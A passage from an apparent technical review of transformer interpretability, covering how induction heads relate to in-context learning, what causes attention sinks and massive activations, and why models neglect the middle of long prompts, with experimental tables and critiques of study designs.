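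The table shows clear harm from removing induction heads, which does not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Sabry and Belz did not spare heads that also carry function vectors, and when Yin and Steinhardt left out that control, they too found that removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads.

Comparing induction heads with other heads also can't show whether attention matters more than the MLP layers. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the strongest induction head from each of several small models and, separately, the whole MLP block in the same layer. The test was a synthetic copying task, where the case for induction heads is strongest. Removing the MLP block did comparable or greater damage than removing the head. In Pythia-70M, for example, the in-context score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head.

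An MLP block is much larger than one head, and setting its output to zero may disrupt everything that later layers do, so the resulting harm does not show that MLPs do the copying. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction heads are causally involved, and the evidence for that varied by model. Removing the induction head did significantly more harm than removing random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family.

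### Training without the reward for copying

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the developmental claim by removing most of the benefit a model gets from learning to copy. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

The model reads ordinary text, but the loss leaves out every token that it could predict by induction. A token at position t is left out if the pair formed by it and the token before it has already occurred in the same context. If U is the set of remaining positions, the loss is

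L = −(1/|U|) × the sum over t in U of log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

After "Mrs Dursley", for instance, a second "Dursley" following "Mrs" doesn't count. The model still sees it, but gains nothing from predicting it.

"Potter" after "Mrs" still counts towards the loss because that pair is new, so a model that wrongly copies "Dursley" there is penalised. HAPAX therefore removes the reward for correct copying but keeps the penalty for incorrect copying, which to some extent trains the model against copying. This may explain why six of the ten heads with the best prefix matching in the HAPAX model lowered the right token's logit, compared with two in the ordinary model.

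Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, whose mask covered 31.7% of the tokens. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the HAPAX model did not show the abrupt jump during training.

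Learning from a third fewer tokens might make any model worse at copying, so the experiment included a control model with the same number of tokens masked in each context, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model's low accuracy therefore came from which tokens were masked. It was also worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 3.76 at the same point, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the control.

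They then gave the models 34 few-shot tasks that call for a new answer, such as "Cairo" in the example about capitals, with five examples in each prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the right answer never appeared among the examples.

| Tasks | Ordinary model, standard prompts | HAPAX, standard prompts | Ordinary model, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
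|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

On standard prompts, the HAPAX model did almost as well overall as the ordinary model, despite copying poorly. It did much worse on sentence-level tasks, but the ordinary model's lead there came mostly from repeating answers it had seen in the examples. The ordinary model's accuracy on these tasks fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the right answer was not among the examples.

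The HAPAX model's lead of 22.1% to 15.1% doesn't necessarily mean that it was better at learning the tasks. When the right answer is missing from the examples, copying any of their answers is wrong, so a model trained against copying has an advantage. The safer conclusion is that suppressing copying did not prevent this kind of learning. Both models acquired this ability at about the same time. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for these tasks, which suggests that the usual surge of induction heads isn't a necessary step.

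Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This score worsened as the HAPAX model trained, even though the model was learning few-shot tasks. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts where copying could predict neither token. On these texts, the ordinary model's score showed no sudden jump and was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The original score therefore seems to track copying more than in-context learning in general.

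HAPAX still had about a third of the ordinary model's copying accuracy at the end, so the experiment can't show that few-shot learning needs no induction at all. A stricter version also left out near matches, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It masked 52.5% of tokens and cut copying accuracy by 89%. When the examples didn't contain the answer, this model beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they differed significantly, but on standard prompts it did so on only 7 of 24. Heavier masking also removes useful training signal unrelated to copying, so the model's worse results are hard to interpret.

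The main comparison used a single random seed. Two further seeds, run with different numerical precision and hardware, gave similar trends, as did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. The randomly masked model trained for only about a quarter of the full run, so it is a control for the early loss of copying but not for the final few-shot scores. Many of those scores were also low, and nobody has repeated the experiment on models close to the size of current commercial ones.

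### Data, architecture and tuning

Induction heads might carry out some in-context learning, but a separate question is why a model learns from context at all. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using a task small enough to control the data exactly. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight images with their labels, followed by an image whose label the model had to predict.

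Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the final character also appeared three times among the eight labelled images, so the model could instead look up its label there. Natural text is bursty in a similar way, since a rare name tends to appear several times in one document and not at all in others. To see which strategy a model had learned, Chan and colleagues showed it two unfamiliar characters with the arbitrary labels 0 and 1. The model could not have memorised these labels, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

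Transformers learned to use the context only if the training data were bursty *and* included many characters, each rare. Giving each character several possible labels and varying its images also helped. These changes generally made memorising harder, and most models learned one strategy at the expense of the other. A model could do both when character frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which the character of rank x appears in proportion to 1/x^α. The best α was about 1, roughly the value for natural languages.

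Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with two recurrent networks, a simple one and an LSTM, which has a more elaborate memory. They matched the networks for depth, width and number of parameters and searched over training settings. Neither recurrent network ever beat chance at learning from context. Chan and colleagues concluded that learning from context needs both the right data and the right architecture. Because the two interact, the ability can't be divided into a part due to each.

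Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, repeated the image task with 13 architectures and 1,512 training runs. They confirmed that no architecture learned from context without bursty data. With bursty data, every architecture except one simple convolutional network learned from context in the best runs, including all three recurrent networks. On average the recurrent networks still failed, and Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to luck in their search over settings.

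An architecture's performance depends on choices such as the learning rate, the number of layers and the random starting weights. The claim that an architecture can't learn from context covers every reasonable combination of these, but an experiment tries only some. Even many failures may only mean that the researchers missed a combination that works, while a single success refutes the claim. Matching two networks for size doesn't solve this, because the best learning rate for a transformer may be a bad one for an LSTM.

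Successes can be rare enough to miss. RetNet, a more recent alternative to the transformer, learned from context in 2 of Lee and colleagues' 108 runs. If each run independently has that chance of success, a set of 20 runs will contain no successes 69% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success would require about 160 runs.

An architecture's best run shows whether it can learn from context, but the remaining claim is about how readily it does, which the average over runs shows. On average, transformers learned from context much more readily than recurrent networks, which may matter more in practice than what is possible in principle. But Lee and colleagues found that several architectures without attention heads, including Mamba and Hyena, also learned from context consistently when the data were bursty enough. And when half the sequences were bursty, a Llama-style transformer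 strongly favoured learning from context while a GPT-2-style one did not, so "the transformer" is too broad a category to be the cause.

Lee and colleagues also trained their architectures on simple children's stories. Most of the architectures showed the same abrupt jump in the loss-based score that Olsson and colleagues had seen, although most have no attention heads and so can't have induction heads in the usual sense. They may well have learned to copy in some other way, so the jump alone does not indicate any particular mechanism.

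In the image task, the correct label is in the prompt whenever learning from context is possible. The model has to recognise a similar image and copy its label, which is close to the loose matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed. So these experiments are about how copying from context arises, and they may not apply to tasks like the one about capitals.

Changing the architecture can also reduce a model's need for induction heads. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), the model has an extra output component that can point to an earlier position and copy the token there. The final probabilities are a mixture:

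p(next token) = (1 − λ) × p(ordinary output) + λ × p(copied token)

The model computes λ, a number between 0 and 1, at every step. Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without this component. On short random sequences, they counted four induction heads in the models with it and 13 to 15 in those without. Yet most of the models with the component repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every tested length, while ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew longer. Induction heads therefore seem to be how transformers usually copy when their architecture has no better mechanism for it. The new models also did better on long few-shot prompts, with an average score of 28.3 against 20.7 for full-attention models, but they predicted text better in general, so copying may not explain the higher score.

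### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that induction heads produce copying is well supported. Olsson and colleagues' ablations support it directly in small models, and HAPAX reduced both copying and induction heads at 1 billion parameters. The MLP layers may also be necessary, and other model designs can copy while relying less on these heads.

Copying helps with few-shot tasks when the answer is in the prompt. The HAPAX model did worse than the ordinary one on all but one of the tasks of this kind where they differed significantly. When the model has to produce a new answer, the evidence favours function-vector heads over induction heads in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and a model can learn such tasks without the usual surge in induction heads. Induction may still contribute, particularly early in training or in very small models.

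The evidence doesn't support the broadest claim, that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models. The main argument for it was that induction heads formed at the same time as a jump in a score for in-context learning, but that score turned out to measure mostly copying.

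## Attention fixed on the first token: retraining with altered architectures

Researchers have made unusually detailed architecture swaps to find out what causes *attention sinks*, heads that put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B were sinks on ordinary text and 91% were on random tokens, so the first token's meaning can't be why heads attend to it. Even a model as small as Pythia-14M has sinks.

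The first token usually also has *massive activations*. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a few values inside a model can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In Llama-2-7B they occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and they barely change with the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that such activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and turned into infinities.

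The usual explanation of sinks starts from softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights:

weight on token j = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score of k) over all visible tokens k)

The weights are always positive and add up to one, so a head that responds only to apostrophes must still attend to something when there is no apostrophe. It can attend to a token from which it copies almost nothing. If a head puts 95% of its attention on a token whose copied vector is zero, its output is a twentieth of what it would be if all its attention went to the other tokens in the same proportions. The first token is convenient for this because every later position can see it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, call this explanation widely discussed, and two results from Gu and colleagues support it. In Llama-3-8B, the vectors that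 heads copy from the first token are much shorter than those from other tokens. No sinks formed when Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not add up to one.

### How finished models produce sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, began by tracing both phenomena through finished Llama and Qwen models. The MLP layers in these models use a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies two functions of the input together. In one or two early layers, this makes the output in a few coordinates grow with the square of the input:

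output in coordinate k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Here h is the layer's normalised input, s is a direction that all the affected coordinates share, and λₖ is unusually large. In Llama-2-7B, h always has length 64, so an input pointing exactly along s gives 4,096λₖ, while one whose cosine similarity with s is 0.1 gives 41λₖ. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt, which aligns it with s. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues checked, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

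The next step depends on normalisation. Before each attention layer, the model rescales the residual stream at every position to a fixed length:

normalised h = √d × h / (length of h), where d is the number of coordinates

Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 and the rest are about 1. After rescaling, the large one is about 64 and the rest are about 0.06. This removes almost all the differences between one first token and another, so the heads receive practically the same vector each time, and a head can learn to give that vector a high score. Near the end of the network, another layer adds opposite values that cancel the massive activations.

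Interventions on trained models support parts of this account. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single input coordinate of an MLP layer controls whether its output contains massive activations. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held the three massive coordinates in Llama-3-8B at zero or at their median values throughout the network. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, while attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. Doing the same to three random coordinates had almost no effect. However, the intervention raised the model's loss from 3.2 to 14.1 nats, which is worse than the roughly 11.8 it would get by giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The model was therefore badly broken, and Li tested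 only eight sequences.

The same intervention damaged GPT-2 and Pythia-410M but left their sinks in place. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) describes the different mechanism behind GPT-2's sinks. The first MLP layer turns the vector that marks position 1 into one with a few very large coordinates. Later heads add a fixed vector, the query bias, when scoring positions, and their weights match this bias with those coordinates.

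| Change to GPT-2 | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zero the query biases | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the marker for position 2 | 0.017 |
| Skip all MLP layers | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three largest coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's own vector, keeping its position marker | 0.561 |

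The three largest coordinates are the ones Li held fixed without weakening the sink. Both interventions stop heads from reading those coordinates, so it is odd that only one had an effect. Perhaps removing such large values from the residual stream made normalisation magnify whatever else marks the first position. Zeroing the key weights would not cause that magnification.

Every part of this mechanism matters in GPT-2, but Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each part is missing from some other models that still have attention sinks. Many of these models have no query biases, and some experimental transformers have no MLP layers or no position markers.

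*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from already trained models. It attributes sinks to massive activations rather than softmax, partly because sinks appear only in layers after the massive activations begin. This order is consistent with sinks depending on massive activations in those models, but it can't show that a model trained without massive activations would have no sinks.

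### Retraining without SwiGLU

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one element at a time. They report training each model on 100 billion tokens, but the step count and batch size they list multiply to only 10 billion, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

They report each model's perplexity, its sink ratio and the size of its largest activation. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives over 30% of the attention on average. The first table shows the results of replacing the SwiGLU MLP layers.

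| In place of the MLP layers | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (unchanged) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU, an older two-matrix design | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| A single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| More attention layers | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Early SwiGLU layers generate the massive activations in finished Llama models. But the GELU model, which has no SwiGLU layers, developed activations nearly as large and had more sinks. The linear and attention-only models also had sinks, and their large values built up gradually over many layers instead of appearing in one or two.

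So a component can produce an effect in one network even though the effect would have arisen without it. Ablating the SwiGLU layers of a trained Llama model cannot reveal this, because the rest of the network was trained with those layers in place. Conversely, someone who knew only that GELU models have massive activations might wrongly conclude that SwiGLU has nothing to do with them in Llama.

### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

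Llama normalises the input to each layer but not the output, so a layer can add values of any size to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues tried three alternatives. "Sandwich" normalisation also rescales each layer's output. A variant normalises only the queries and keys (the vectors that heads compare when scoring positions) instead of the whole input to attention. DynamicTanh drops rescaling and squashes each coordinate separately into a limited range.

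| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only (unchanged) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalisation reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio barely changed. Sinks can therefore form without massive activations, even though the two nearly always occur together in standard models. This is compatible with Li's result, because massive activations carry the sinks in Llama-3-8B, while a similar model trained with different normalisation develops sinks by some other means.

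Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about what counts as massive. They say that massive activations emerged in the attention-only model, with a value of 637, but that sandwich normalisation suppressed them, with a value of 520. The values of 92 and 153 are better evidence for sinks without massive activations. The GELU result doesn't depend on which threshold we use.

They also produced the reverse, massive activations with few sinks, by changing which positions in a text counted towards the training loss.

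| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 4,096 (unchanged) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

In the last two rows, about 4,096 positions still count in each text, so less training signal can't explain the drop in sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help a model make predictions from short contexts, by letting some heads ignore distant text. However, they measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and the models in the last three rows were never trained on predictions that early in a text, so the heads might behave differently on longer texts.

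### Head size and gates

A head's dimension is the number of coordinates in its queries and keys. Sun and colleagues expected that a larger dimension would make it easier for a head to separate the first token's vector from the others. They first tested this with 32 heads in every layer, so reducing the dimension also reduced overall attention capacity. They then adjusted the number of heads to keep the total at 4,096 coordinates per layer.

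| Head dimension | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Sink ratio, fixed total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.0% (512 heads) |
| 16 | 9.8% | 30.8% (256 heads) |
| 32 | 27.9% | 41.1% (128 heads) |
| 64 | 37.7% | 44.1% (64 heads) |
| 128 (unchanged) | 46.0% | 46.0% (32 heads) |

The first comparison overstates the effect of head dimension. Going from 32 to 128 coordinates raised the sink ratio by 18 percentage points when total capacity also grew, but by only 5 when it didn't. Very small heads had a much lower ratio in both comparisons. However, the model with 512 heads per layer still had more sinks than the unchanged model, about 56 per layer (11.0% of 512) compared with about 15.

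Gates had a clearer effect. If sinks are a way to switch a head off, then a head with another off switch shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, supplied such a switch by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

gated output = output × sigmoid(xW)

Here x is the model's representation of the current token, W is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function gives numbers between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. Average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

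Sun and colleagues repeated this with several kinds of gate.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Depends on the current representation, one per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Depends on the current representation, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Depends on the current representation, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
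| Learned but fixed, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |

The fixed gates serve as a control. They sit in the same place and also multiply the output, but they don't vary with the text, and the models that have them still have sinks. Therefore the ability to switch individual heads off according to the context removes sinks, not just the presence of a gate. This is the strongest evidence from the retraining experiments that sinks act as off switches.

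### What a fair comparison has to match

Sun and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, while leaving the architecture alone.

| Learning rate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| 0.0003 (unchanged) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
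| 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |

Changing only the learning rate moved the sink ratio between 18.6% and 51.5%. In models with about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues also raised the share of sink heads from 15% to 41% by increasing weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

This makes it risky to credit a difference in sinks to the architecture. A fair swap has to match at least five things:

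- **Parameters.** A SwiGLU layer of the size used here has three matrices with about 135 million weights in total, while a GELU layer of the same width has two, with about 90 million. Sun and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the width. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the MLP layers of their 1.7-billion-parameter models to make room for the gates. For a larger model, they showed that gates with 1.6 million extra parameters lowered perplexity more than 400 million parameters added elsewhere did.
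- **Tuning.** Each design needs its own search over settings, as the experiments on recurrent networks and learning from context also showed. In one set of Qiu and colleagues' models, gating improved perplexity from 7.421 to 7.288 at a learning rate of 0.004, and from 9.195 to 7.325 at 0.008. Testing only the higher rate would have made the benefit look 14 times as large.
- **Training tokens.** When Sun and colleagues doubled the training data, the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3% and the largest activation fell by half.
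- **Loss.** Models can see the same tokens and still differ in how well they predict text. The model with linear layers had a perplexity of 12.5 against the baseline's 10.1, so it would be worth comparing it with an earlier version of the baseline that predicts equally badly. Matching tokens and matching loss usually call for two separate comparisons.
- **Random seeds.** Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds, so nobody can tell whether the change from 46.0% to 44.7% under sandwich normalisation is real or noise.

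These problems weaken some of the conclusions more than others. GELU's sink ratio was 23 points higher than SwiGLU's, but the learning rate can account for 33 points, so the claim that GELU encourages sinks is weak. The claim that sinks can arise without SwiGLU is much safer, because a single model without SwiGLU that has sinks is enough to show it. The results for gating (4.5%) and altered normalisation (largest activations of 92 and 153) are also safer, because they are far below anything that changing the learning rate produced.

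### A proof that softmax attention needs a sink

Retraining experiments cover only the models that someone has trained. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved a result about every possible setting of a model's weights, for one artificial task.

Each sequence in the task has a start token with no content, followed by ordinary tokens and one trigger token, all with random content. The model must output the average content of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. Some attention heads in real language models behave similarly. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text, and one in Llama-2-7B is active on computer code but attends to the first token on ordinary prose.

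The theorem for one layer says that for any small ε and δ, there is an error level η with the following property. If a softmax attention model's worst error on the task is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

attention on the start token ≥ 1 − ε at every position after the start except the trigger

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose an accurate model leaves a noticeable share of its attention on ordinary tokens at positions where it should output zero.
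2. What it copies from those tokens must then be almost zero. (The proof uses short sequences to rule out the possibility that several tokens cancel out.)
3. This has to hold for many tokens, including some pair z and z′ with different content.
4. Put z before a trigger in one sequence and z′ before the same trigger in another. The right answers differ by (z − z′)/2.
5. The model copies almost nothing from either token, so it can't produce that difference, and at least one answer is wrong.

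The only way out is to attend to the start token, which has no content to lose.

ReLU attention replaces every negative score with zero and doesn't make the weights add up to one, so a head can attend to nothing. Ran-Milo constructed a one-layer model with ReLU attention that solves the task perfectly without a sink. Small models of up to four layers formed sinks when trained with softmax attention but not when trained with ReLU attention.

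An untried learning rate or random seed could overturn a conclusion drawn from training runs, but not this theorem. However, the theorem holds only under its assumptions. The model in the proof has only attention layers, whereas in a real transformer an MLP layer might cancel an unwanted output. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position, so it can't explain why 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B are sinks. It also assumes that the model solves the task almost perfectly, which a language model doesn't have to do. For language models, the proof supports the claim that a softmax head needs somewhere harmless to attend if it has to report content on some occasions and output nothing on others, and no other part of the model can cancel its output. Whether most sinks exist for that reason is an empirical question.

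Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*. They argue that training can push softmax attention onto one token even when the task doesn't require it. In a simplified model of one head, a token that is slightly more useful than average gains attention. The extra attention speeds up changes to what the head copies from that token, which makes the token even more useful. For a standard classification loss, they prove that all the attention ends up on a single token, although many distributions that spread attention more evenly would work equally well. Sigmoid attention without normalisation didn't show this effect, because each weight can grow without taking attention from the others.

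Replacing softmax can't settle which explanation is right, because sinks should disappear under both. Gated models are more informative because they keep softmax. If softmax training were enough to create sinks, sinks should still form in heads with a gate, but the sink ratio fell to 4.5%. This favours the off-switch explanation, although gated heads might still concentrate their attention on a different token in each context, which the sink ratio would not detect.

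## Neglect of the middle of long prompts: architecture and data as rival causes

Many models use a fact less reliably when it is in the middle of a long prompt than when it is near the beginning or end. This effect of position is related to attention sinks, but it shows up in a model's answers, while attention sinks are visible only inside the model. Some researchers attribute the effect to architecture and others to training data, and experiments support both explanations.

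In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a real search query followed or preceded by 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, higher when the passage was near the start or end of the prompt than when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the passage was in the middle. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages, although it scored 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer.

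Liu and colleagues also found early hints that both architecture and training matter. Encoder-decoder models, which read the prompt in both directions before writing anything, were fairly insensitive to position on prompts no longer than their training sequences, but showed a U-shaped performance curve on longer ones.

### How much of it remains

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on newer models, with 20 documents and 500 questions in each language. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst accuracy across five positions.

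| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the curves are still U-shaped, but they are shallow. They became flatter still when DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering.

Some of the improvement since 2023 may come from an easier test. Liu and colleagues filled the prompt with passages that a search system had judged relevant to the question, while Li and colleagues drew theirs at random. The smallest gaps are also close to what chance could produce. At 80% accuracy, a score based on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the best of five scores will nearly always be somewhat above the worst. (Using the same questions at every position makes the noise smaller than this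 suggests.)

Newer models can still fail badly on other tasks. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a maths problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other material. When that material was solved maths problems, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy was 96% with the problem at the end and 8% with it in the middle. Accuracy fell by 32 points for its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and changed by at most 4 points for three other recent models. When the other material was unanswered problems, accuracy fell by between 16 and 56 points for all four recent models.

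These failures may have little to do with finding information. In the five older models tested, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models were often answering the wrong problem, which is an easy mistake when the right one doesn't come just before the reply. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare the middle with the start, so their results can't show a U-shaped curve.

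The curve is not always U-shaped. In *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with up to 128,000 tokens, models often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start. On *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence. So a theory of position bias has to explain when the U-shaped curve appears as well as why.

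### The case for architecture

Attention in most language models is causal, meaning each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, treat this rule, called the causal mask, as a graph. Each token is a point, with an arrow from token j to token i if i can attend to j. Information reaches the last token along paths of arrows, one arrow per layer. With four tokens and two layers, four paths lead from the first token to the last, three from the second, two from the third, and one from the last token to itself.

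Earlier tokens have more paths through the network, so their influence builds up with depth. Wu and colleagues prove that in a network with only attention and bounded weights, each added layer makes every position draw more of its information from the first token, whatever the text is about. This would explain why models neglect the middle of a long prompt, but it also predicts that they neglect the end even more.

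Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, adds residual connections, the additions that carry each position's vector past a layer unchanged, and considers a network before any training. With random weights, a head's scores are all close to zero, so it spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can see. If we ignore the MLP layers, which don't move information between positions, each layer does roughly this:

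N = (1 − α)I + αM

M replaces each position's vector with the average of that vector and all earlier ones. I leaves every vector unchanged. The weight given to the averaging is α, which is between 0 and 1.

Take four tokens and two layers. Without residual connections (α = 1), the last position ends up with an average of four vectors, each of which is already an average. The first token makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Its influence is therefore

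(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52

The second token is missing from the first vector, so its influence is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.27. With equal mixing (α = 1/2), two layers give

N² = (I + 2M + M²) / 4

The last token now has an influence of (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.0625) / 4 = 0.39, mostly because the residual connections carry it straight through. The table also applies the formula to ten layers.

| Influence on the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
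|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no residual connections | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, equal mixing | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Ten layers, equal mixing | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The second row is a lopsided U, but with ten layers the U disappears and the first token dominates again. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that, with any fixed amount of mixing, influence eventually collapses onto the first token as layers are added. A U therefore requires residual connections strong enough for the network's depth, and training can change their strength relative to attention.

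Chowdhury then measured influence in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network reading 2,048 tokens, using a gradient, which shows how much the output at the last position would change if the vector at an earlier position changed very slightly. Influence plotted against position formed a U, and its rank correlation with the theory's prediction was 0.99. Removing the positional encoding, which gives heads information about how far apart tokens are, made almost no difference. The U was deeper in the trained network, where the highest influence was about 1,000 times the lowest, compared with about 100 times before training.

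Gradient influence and retrieval accuracy are different measures, as Chowdhury acknowledges. An untrained network can't answer questions, so it has no meaningful accuracy curve. Even in a trained network, a fact in the middle of the prompt may have little influence on average but still determine the answer whenever an attention head retrieves it.

The theory also does not easily explain the right-hand side of the accuracy curve. In Chowdhury's formula, influence falls from the first token to the second-last, then jumps at the last, so the third token has the least influence in the four-token example. In Liu and colleagues' test, the prompt ends with the question and the word "Answer:", so the jump would raise the influence of the end of the question, not of the last passage. If influence determined accuracy, an untrained network's biases would make the last passage the worst place for the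 answer, but in practice it is one of the best. Chowdhury reports that training spreads the final peak over the last 10 to 15% of the tokens. This could account for the high accuracy there, but training would then be part of the explanation.

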